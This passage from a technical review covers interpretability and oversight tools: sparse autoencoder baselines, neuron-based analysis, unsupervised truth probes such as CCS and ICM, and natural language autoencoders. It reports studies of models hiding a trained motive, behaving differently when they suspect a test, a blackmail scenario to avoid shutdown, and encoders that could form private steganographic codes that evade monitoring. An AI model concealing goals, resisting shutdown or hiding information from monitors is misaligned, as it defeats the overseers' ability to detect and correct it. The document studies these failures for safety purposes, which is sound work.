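Heap and colleagues randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random ones of similar magnitude, and in another they used the model as it was before training. They trained SAEs on each version and sampled 100 latents per SAE. A language model then described each latent and used the description to judge whether the latent fired on marked words in a text.

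In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models. As a control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. A network can therefore score highly without training, but high scores seem to require that a word enter the network in the same form each time.

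Heap and colleagues offer an explanation in which the SAE is not at fault. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where z lists the active features and the columns of D are their directions. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same. If "serendipitous" has its own direction in the input, it will usually also have one after the random layer, and an SAE can assign a latent to it. Describing that latent as "fires on the word serendipitous" would be correct and score well. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in small experiments the outputs of random nonlinear networks could be even easier to encode sparsely than their inputs. Heap and colleagues do not determine how much each effect contributes in a full transformer.

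So an SAE on a random network may give accurate information about the text, but not about anything the network learned. A high average interpretability score doesn't show which kind of information an SAE provides.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words, and this did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models most latents stayed tied to one or a few words. The spread is useful only together with evidence that the latents have a coherent meaning, because it was also high in the control with inconsistent word vectors, whose latents were almost impossible to describe.

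Results from chess are consistent with this. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, are less likely to already be sparse features of the input. If so, a concept that isn't visible in individual words is a better subject for a null test than one like "legal terminology".

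### Probes and neurons as baselines

A random dictionary is a weak baseline for someone choosing an oversight tool. A comparison with simpler methods is more practical, and several studies from 2025 found that SAEs did poorly against them. Korznikov and colleagues cite *AxBench*, in which Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did, and a report by a Google DeepMind team that deprioritized SAE research after negative results on practical tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also notes that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries.

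A labelled probe has an advantage because it is trained to optimise what the test measures, whereas an SAE is trained without labels for the concept. These results are thus a good reason to use a probe when labels are available, as they are for many kinds of harmful text. They are weaker evidence about cases where nobody knows what to label. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) similarly found that probes could substantially outperform simply asking the model, but only with enough training examples.

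Analyzing the model's own neurons requires neither labels nor a dictionary. Each neuron in a transformer's MLP block computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the model's running activation. Researchers largely abandoned neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

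Part of the SAEs' apparent advantage over neurons came from how earlier studies made the comparison. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that determines whether Llama 3.1 8B writes "is" or "are" after a given subject. Earlier studies had treated the components of an MLP block's output as its neurons. Using the activations inside the block instead made the sets about 100 times smaller. SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller sets with the older method of scoring each unit's importance, but a better method removed the difference. With that method, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

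Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October 2026. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones. He concludes that researchers can study networks directly, without first training an SAE to untangle them. He warns that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

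*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a different Qwen model. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This resembles the task on which soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.88, so high accuracy isn't strong evidence for neurons either. A better test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, which requires the description to capture something the model uses.

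*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), produced by Anthropic's Fellows Program in November 2026, provides related evidence. It examines both what makes a neuron fire and what the neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when it fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it fires for the fourth Gospel, so its output connects inputs that otherwise look unrelated. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This differs from Cammarata's 90 percent claim because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

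*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges how simple this makes a network. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. This doesn't conflict with Arora and colleagues' result, because their 200 neurons were enough for only one grammatical choice. But nobody can read 286,000 neuron descriptions per token, however clear each one is, so an SAE's short list of active latents is still attractive.

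In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

### The case for trained SAEs

The best argument for SAEs is that they can find things nobody thought to label. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, as an example of interpretability work that identifies risks. The study compared SAE latents before and after training a model on narrow bad examples, and found a latent associated with a toxic persona. Changing the model's activations along that latent's direction increased or reduced the misaligned behaviour. Random-baseline results about average latents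 don't undermine this finding, because the evidence for it is an intervention on one particular latent.

A null test for such a finding is to intervene along random directions of the same length and see whether behaviour changes as much. The finding should also be compared with results from rival methods. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, so an SAE would have to reveal behaviours that neurons don't, or reveal the same ones sooner, to justify training it.

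Anthropic's interpretability team did much of the early work on SAEs. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team has since moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable components. It now concentrates on safety work that could have an effect within 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words.

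## Unsupervised truth probes and the answers that satisfy them trivially

Labelled probes often beat SAEs at detecting a known concept, but for some questions nobody can supply the labels. If a model designs a chemical plant and describes it as safe, the people checking may not know whether that is true, or whether the model's activations indicate otherwise. Unsupervised truth probes are meant to work without labels. They search the activations for a feature that behaves as truth must, for example by taking opposite values for a statement and its negation, and treat that feature as a measure of what the model represents as true.

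### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS takes yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two copies of each, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The language model processes both copies, called a contrast pair, and CCS records the activation at the end of each.

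One copy is true and the other false, but they also end in different words, which is a much more obvious difference. CCS therefore normalises the activations. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. If p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" copy and p₋ the one for the "No" copy, training minimises the average of

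(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Burns and colleagues noticed that a probe could get zero loss by answering 0.5 to everything, so they added the second term, the confidence loss. The table shows how several probes would score on a set of questions where half the answers are "Yes".

| What the probe reports | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Information about the truth |
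|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every text | 0 | 0.25 | 0 bits |
| "False" for every text | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| "Yes" to every question | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| The right answer to every question | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| The wrong answer to every question | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| An unrelated feature that splits every pair | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

The confidence term rules out the answer 0.5, much as variance terms rule out constant image embeddings. But a probe that answers "Yes" to every question is just as uninformative, and its loss is zero. Only the normalisation rules out this probe, because after the subtraction, the average score before conversion to a probability is the same for "Yes" copies as for "No" copies. A linear probe therefore can't put all the "Yes" copies above 0.5 and all the "No" copies below it.

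Neither the CCS loss nor the normalisation favours truth over an unrelated feature that splits the pairs equally well. CCS therefore directly addresses how to exclude empty solutions, but not how to select the right one from those that remain.

The loss also doesn't distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks falsehood. This is less serious, since a few labelled questions would show which one it is. Burns and colleagues reported whichever orientation was more accurate on the test set, so CCS could never score below 50 percent. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the right orientation without labels, presumably because two claims joined by "and" are more often false than either claim alone.

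CCS worked fairly well in tests on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the model directly and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed above 80 percent. Correct answers in the same place had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop.

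They also used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. This method reached 70.1 percent without a consistency or confidence term. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs, in which truth is often the largest remaining difference.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any assignment of yes-or-no answers to questions can have the lowest possible CCS loss. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and each set has a probe with zero loss. Picking out the correct set takes 10 bits of information, none of which comes from the loss.

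A second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly confident. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for the two copies of a question. Changing these to 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer, but the sum still differs from 1 by 0.1. With a version of the confidence term that treats 0 and 1 alike, the total loss is also the same, so one can reverse the answers to any chosen questions without changing it.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested what CCS finds in practice. In their first experiment, they ended each film-review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, and used activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. CCS's accuracy at judging whether the reviews were positive fell to chance, and many probes distinguished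 "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

Both copies of a pair contained the same extra word, so a direction that tracked only that word would have given them the same probability and failed the consistency test. The probes must have used a combination of the word and the label before it. This makes the result more worrying, because it suggests activations contain combinations of features that nobody would think to look for.

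In a more natural experiment, each prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The prompt encouraged this somewhat by describing Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied. A model trained to follow instructions showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking her beliefs.

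A third experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. The example answers in the prompt showed her misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they stayed fairly accurate on other topics. PCA was less affected.

Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the correct answers. The unsupervised probes hadn't collapsed, since their outputs carried a good deal of information about Alice or the extra word.

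### Could something else select the truth?

One could add more consistency conditions, such as rules for "and" and "or". Farquhar and colleagues expect this to remove trivial distractors like "Banana" but not the beliefs of simulated people. A simulated character can think the Earth is flat and still have beliefs that follow the laws of probability.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns's defence is that a model will have only a few truth-like features, so one could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. If there were eight, three bits of outside information would be enough to identify the right one. Questions that no human can answer might help, since a feature that represents human opinion should not indicate a clear answer to them. Farquhar and colleagues think the list would be much longer, because predicting text from the internet requires tracking the beliefs of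 many political groups, cultures and famous people. The disagreement is unresolved because nobody has counted these features.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested whether ruling out empty solutions is enough. They trained probes on Llama 2 7B with each loss term alone. In one version of the consistency-only probe, they ruled out empty solutions by fixing the length of the probe's weights and removing directions in which the training data don't vary. The table gives the average accuracy on five datasets where CCS works well.

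| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, empty solutions barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% | 59% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% | 74% |
| Facts about cities | 99% | 98% | 70% | 67% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% | 64% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% | 58% |

Ruling out the trivial solutions barely helped, while the confidence term alone did nearly as well as the full loss. The confidence term must therefore do more than keep the probe from answering 0.5.

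Suppose the activations hardly vary in some direction, and a probe along it gives the two copies in a pair scores of 0.02 and 0.01. The probabilities are 0.505 and 0.5025, and the consistency loss is about 0.00006. A direction that clearly separates the two copies, with scores of 2 and −1.8, has a loss of about 0.0005. The consistency loss alone therefore favors the direction with almost no variation, even though that direction puts both copies on the same side of 0.5.

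The confidence term excludes the empty solution by pulling the probe towards directions in which activations vary a lot, so it also strongly influences which direction the probe finds. In these datasets truth was usually one of those directions, but the term would pull the probe towards Alice's opinion instead if activations varied more along that direction.

Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to the size of the scores. Their method has an exact solution, so it doesn't depend on random starting weights, and it performs about as well as CCS. It also shows, without labels, when a dataset fails to isolate a single contrasting feature. But if one feature does stand out, the method can't establish that this feature is truth.

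*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies a related weakness in the normalisation step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, which is between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. The proposed fix is to group similar pairs and normalise each group separately.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a stronger method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It doesn't examine activations. Instead, it searches for a set of labels that the model finds coherent, and then uses them as examples in a prompt or as training data for the model. The score for a set of labels is

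score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, ICM hides one label at a time and computes the probability the model gives it after seeing the other labelled examples. It then sums the logarithms of these probabilities. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms in the score. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps changes that raise the score.

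Giving every example the same label is a trivial solution for mutual predictability. If 100 claims are all labeled "True", the model might give each hidden label a probability of 0.99, for a total log probability of −1.0. If the labels are correct and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the total is lower, at −10.5. The contradiction penalty is meant to prevent this trivial solution by penalizing labels that can't all be correct, such as "True" for both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" when comparing two chatbot responses.

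The penalty matters more for some tasks than for others. Without it, the same-label solution almost always appeared on Alpaca, a set of such comparisons, but only rarely on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The rule for TruthfulQA was that two different answers can't both be true. Labelling every answer "False" satisfies this rule, so something else must usually prevent the search from reaching that solution.

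The results were much better than those of CCS. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of models trained on labels from the datasets. These labels are single opinions from crowd workers for Alpaca and reference answers for the other tasks.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Dataset labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
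| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

People scored only about 60 percent on the blog posts, so ICM can bring out an ability that human labellers lack. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. A separate reward model rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels. It scored higher for chat and safety but lower for maths and code.

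"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" argues that mutual predictability answers the objection from Farquhar and colleagues that many features are logically consistent. Mutual predictability narrows the choice, since random labels are hard to predict from one another. But if ICM always labelled the longer response as better, swapping the responses would reverse the label, so the labels would be consistent, and the model could easily predict each one from the others. ICM avoids this only if labels based on helpfulness are even easier for the model to predict.

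Wen and colleagues demonstrated this limit with pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they defined that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. The test is deliberately unfair, since no method could have guessed this preference without labels, but it shows that ICM recovers concepts already salient to the model, meaning ones it readily applies to the task.

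Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. ICM's labels worked better than correct labels that had been randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. That helps performance, but it is a problem for oversight because the mistakes may follow the model's misconceptions.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical defence of such methods. It treats coherence as a preference for behaviour that has a short description under the pretrained model, which guards against overfitting when labels are few. The pretrained model is the best available guide to what is likely because it has learned from the largest sample of data. This is a good reason to expect coherent answers to be right on ordinary questions, but a weaker reason where the wanted answer is unusual or a common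 human error has an equally short description. The paper also describes the full training process as semi-supervised, so labels help select the behaviour too.

Moral questions could be a particularly hard case, since several ethical theories may each give coherent answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM to three moral benchmarks, partly because reference labels are hard to construct when there are multiple moral frameworks.

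### Harder tests in 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy for these methods because truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They removed each of these advantages in turn and tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models.

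Canavan and colleagues replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute, which repeatedly labels examples and feeds those labels back into the prompt. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, had compared ICM with simple alternatives, and Canavan and colleagues report that this method produced labels of similar accuracy. They also left out methods that retrain the model, so their results are only indirect evidence about ICM.

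When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. This fits the idea that a distractor lowers accuracy in proportion to its salience.

A test with political statements was more revealing because it used features already present in real data. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. Even when the prompt was about correctness, the results of every method except combinations of many PCA probes matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. In a similar test with online comments, when the prompt was about sexual explicitness, most methods tracked toxicity at least about as well as explicitness. The stand-in for ICM was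 the exception, so the wording of a prompt can sometimes help select the target.

Rare misbehaviour caused a different problem. The methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on examples that were 99 or 100 percent safe. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen safe sequence would outrank a malicious one; guessing would score 0.5. The only method to exceed 0.75 was a probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

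Normalisation may contribute to this kind of failure. If the right answer is the same for every training example, truth and the final word always change together, and subtracting the averages should remove both. CCS and PCA did get worse when all the maths solutions in the training set were correct, but unexpectedly they did as well as before, or better, when all were wrong.

For the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no agreed truth value. A good method would give the maths solutions extreme scores and the opinions intermediate ones. For every unsupervised method, and for those trained on easier labelled tasks, the maths solutions accounted for less than 60 percent of the variation in scores. A figure of 50 percent would mean that scores for the opinions varied just as much. Some of these methods classified the maths solutions well,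 so even if a probe works on one kind of question, a confident score on another kind doesn't establish that the question has an answer.

Canavan and colleagues warn that someone using such a method to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice might learn of these failures only after serious harm.

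## Natural language autoencoders and the degenerate solutions their authors expected

A truth probe can only answer yes-or-no questions that someone has thought to ask. When a model behaves strangely, auditors often don't know what to ask, so a description of what its activations contain would help them more. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a tool from Anthropic that learns to write such descriptions without labels. Training rewards a description only for how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. The team notes that this objective has at least two degenerate solutions and reports how close its own tools came to them.

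### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the monitored model. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short text about it, which the team calls an explanation. The reconstructor receives only this text and outputs a vector that should match the original activation.

A language model normally first turns each word of its input into a vector. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the rescaled activation replaces that token's vector. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. It reads the explanation inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. The map is necessary because, as Šekrst and Geld note, the reconstructor's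 activation is its state after reading a prompt that contains a description, which differs from the monitored model's state.

The loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, after scaling activations to length 1. If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5 and the NLA's average loss is 0.15, the explained variance is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

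Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, which the team added because plain copies of the model trained unstably. A verbalizer that had never received an activation in place of a word wrote nonsense. The team therefore cut text snippets off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next, with the last feature describing the very end of the snippet. The verbalizer then learned to produce Claude's answer from the monitored model's activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw only the text, not the activation, so its answers were guesses, and the team acknowledges that they introduce unknown biases.

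The second stage improves the reconstruction directly. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbalizer can't, because no gradient passes through the choice of a word. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several explanations, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and training makes the explanations with the smallest errors more probable. The verbalizer's objective is to maximise

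−log(reconstruction error) − β × KL(verbalizer ‖ warm-started verbalizer)

The KL divergence here measures how far the verbalizer's writing has moved from what it wrote after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Explained variance rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the number of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time.

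### Two ways to score well without explaining anything

Complete collapse is a poor solution for an NLA. If the verbalizer wrote the same text for every activation, the reconstructor could do no better than output the mean, and the explained variance would be zero. Unlike the decoder of a text VAE, which also sees the previous words, the reconstructor sees only the verbalizer's text. An explained variance of 0.6 or more therefore shows that the text carries a good deal of information, but not that a person could read it.

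Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two solutions that would score well but be useless. The first is a private code, which they call steganography. Both halves of an NLA are powerful language models that train together, so they could learn to communicate through strings of tokens that only they can decode. A text of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 8,300 bits, and readable English uses only a fraction of that capacity. The second solution is to copy the input. If the explanation repeats the monitored model's input text, the reconstructor can process that text much as the monitored model did and produce a similar activation.

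The first degenerate solution has already occurred. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while explained variance went up, so anyone who watched only explained variance would have thought these runs were going well.

The warm start begins training from explanations that are already coherent summaries, but it doesn't change which solution has the best score. The KL penalty does change the objective, but it discourages departures from the original style rather than preventing them. Suppose the penalty's weight, β, is 0.01 and the warm-started verbalizer would use either of two synonyms with equal probability. If the trained verbalizer always picks one of them to signal something about the activation, the KL divergence rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which adds 0.007 to the penalty. Forty such choices add 0.28. If they let the reconstructor lower its error by a quarter,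 the first term of the objective rises by 0.29, so the code improves the total score while the text still looks like ordinary English.

The verbalizer can't copy the whole input into its explanation, because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and the team trained on activations from longer texts. It does sometimes quote sentences from the input. The team suggests that describing the model's internal processing may be a better use of limited tokens than quoting.

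A short quotation from the input seems to be enough to predict much of an activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text and got an explained variance of 0.64. They also built an NLA whose verbalizer receives the activations at 12 consecutive positions. Its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the input on average, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA, and its explained variance was about 0.8. It did no worse on their auditing tests, so they don't consider the quoting a major problem at present. Still, the 500-token limit is far too loose to prevent a verbalizer from getting much of its score by quoting.

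Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that these safeguards will hold. They think enough optimisation would probably produce a private code eventually, although they haven't seen this in their runs with a warm start. They say that copying could also come to dominate.

More training can also make explanations less useful while they remain readable. Bazzani and Mossing trained 12 NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 500 steps each and tested them along the way. All the test scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became better at revealing a secret word that the model had learned to hide, but worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when a passage's author had lived, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information that helps reconstruction may have displaced information that helps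 an auditor. Kakati's image encoders similarly lost things they had learned while their training loss fell.

### Checks on the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by altering the explanations and measuring how much explained variance dropped. They paraphrased the explanations, which would destroy a code based on synonyms, shuffled the bullet points, which would destroy one based on their order, and translated the text into French, which replaces nearly every word. All three changes caused only small drops, and the drops didn't grow as training went on. This is good evidence that the NLAs' explanations didn't carry much hidden information in their choice or order of words.

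Two other changes caused large drops, which may have grown late in training. One shortened the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims. The team replies that both changes remove information, so a drop is expected. This seems right for the shortened version. The other result is less reassuring, because the reconstructor evidently used information in contradictory claims that a human reader would treat as noise.

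A code can also survive paraphrase and translation if it is in the claims themselves. Suppose a verbalizer described every recipe as a chemistry experiment and every news report as a press release. The reconstructor could learn to undo these substitutions, even from a paraphrase or a French translation. Detecting this requires comparing the claims with the text that the monitored model was reading.

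When the team did so, it found false claims at a substantial rate. That rate stayed roughly flat during training, though it rose in later experiments with other models. In one example, an NLA's explanation of a passage on Korean history included a historical chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. The team therefore recommends reading explanations for their themes.

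The reconstructor helps somewhat in telling true claims from false ones, since deleting a true claim from an explanation usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more harm than deleting a false claim on an unrelated one, so some false claims helped with reconstruction. Both effects were too noisy to settle whether any particular claim was true. All these checks also concern claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it, and claims about the model's reasoning can't be verified that way.

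Writing quality declined steadily over training, which is unsurprising because nothing rewarded it. The logarithm in the reward may have made this worse. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but noticeably improved the writing at the same explained variance.

The explanations did become more informative by another measure. The team set five tasks in which a grader used the explanations to predict something about the text or the model's behaviour, and scores for the NLAs of three Claude models improved with training. Some gains were small. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent on one classification task. The team notes that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tasks can therefore show that an NLA is improving, but not that it reveals anything one couldn't learn by reading the input.

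### What auditors learned from them

The best evidence that the explanations are useful comes from a case where they led to a discovery the team could confirm in another way. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the explanations mentioned that language long before the model used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

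The model seemed to keep treating the user's real language as something other than English. The team suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. A reader who distrusts all NLA explanations can still accept this result, because the faulty examples exist whether or not the explanations were accurate.

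The team also tested whether changing an explanation would change the model's behaviour. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The team took the explanation at one token of the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had a smaller effect. So the reconstructor had learned roughly the ordinary meanings of these words. However, the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

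#### Evaluation awareness

Safety tests are less informative if the model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested. Models sometimes write down this suspicion, but they might also have it without doing so. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and asked a grader whether the NLA's explanations referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 explanations did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1 percent in ordinary user conversations. In the destructive-behaviour test, the model never wrote down any such suspicion.

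A model's suspicion isn't directly observable, so the team made three changes that should raise or lower it:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The rate was above 5 percent on ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never expressed suspicion in writing.
- They added a vector to the model's activations that represents being in a test, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, the rate rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it.
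- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These results support the team's conclusion that NLAs can detect unspoken suspicion, but to different degrees. The first and third changes alter the text. A verbalizer that responded only to the format of a benchmark would also mention tests more often on benchmarks, and less often after someone had disguised them. The second change is more informative because it acts on the activations, showing that an NLA can describe a representation of being tested when researchers add one. It is harder to establish whether the same words mean the same thing when nobody has added a vector.

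The percentages mean little, as the team acknowledges. With 50 explanations per transcript, a false alarm in one of every 1,000 explanations would flag about 5 percent of transcripts. The measure can also miss clear cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model wrote about being tested in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. Even tokens right next to such a remark had explanations that didn't mention a test.

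#### The audit game

In a harder test, the team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models (the models that score responses during training). Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent then investigated the model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them, not just list its odd habits.

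According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won the game 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the game. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of a reward model's bias. The NLA's explanations contained that idea and sometimes named the Oxford study, although the NLA's training text included nothing about it.

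This is an advantage over SAEs, with some qualifications. The agents still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts. An NLA trained on a later layer didn't produce the revealing phrases, so an auditor who had chosen that layer would have learned less. When agents could search only the early part of the training data, which contained the invented documents, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't improve their results.

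It is also unclear where the telling phrases came from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained that model's information about the Oxford study. A phrase in an explanation could reflect the activation, or the verbalizer could have produced it from its weights after detecting a related topic. This makes no difference to the agent, since the study was the cause, but it matters when someone treats an explanation as evidence of what the model was representing at a particular moment. The team lists this as a limitation of the method, noting that a full language model can make inferences that go beyond the activation.

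### False guesses with almost the same score

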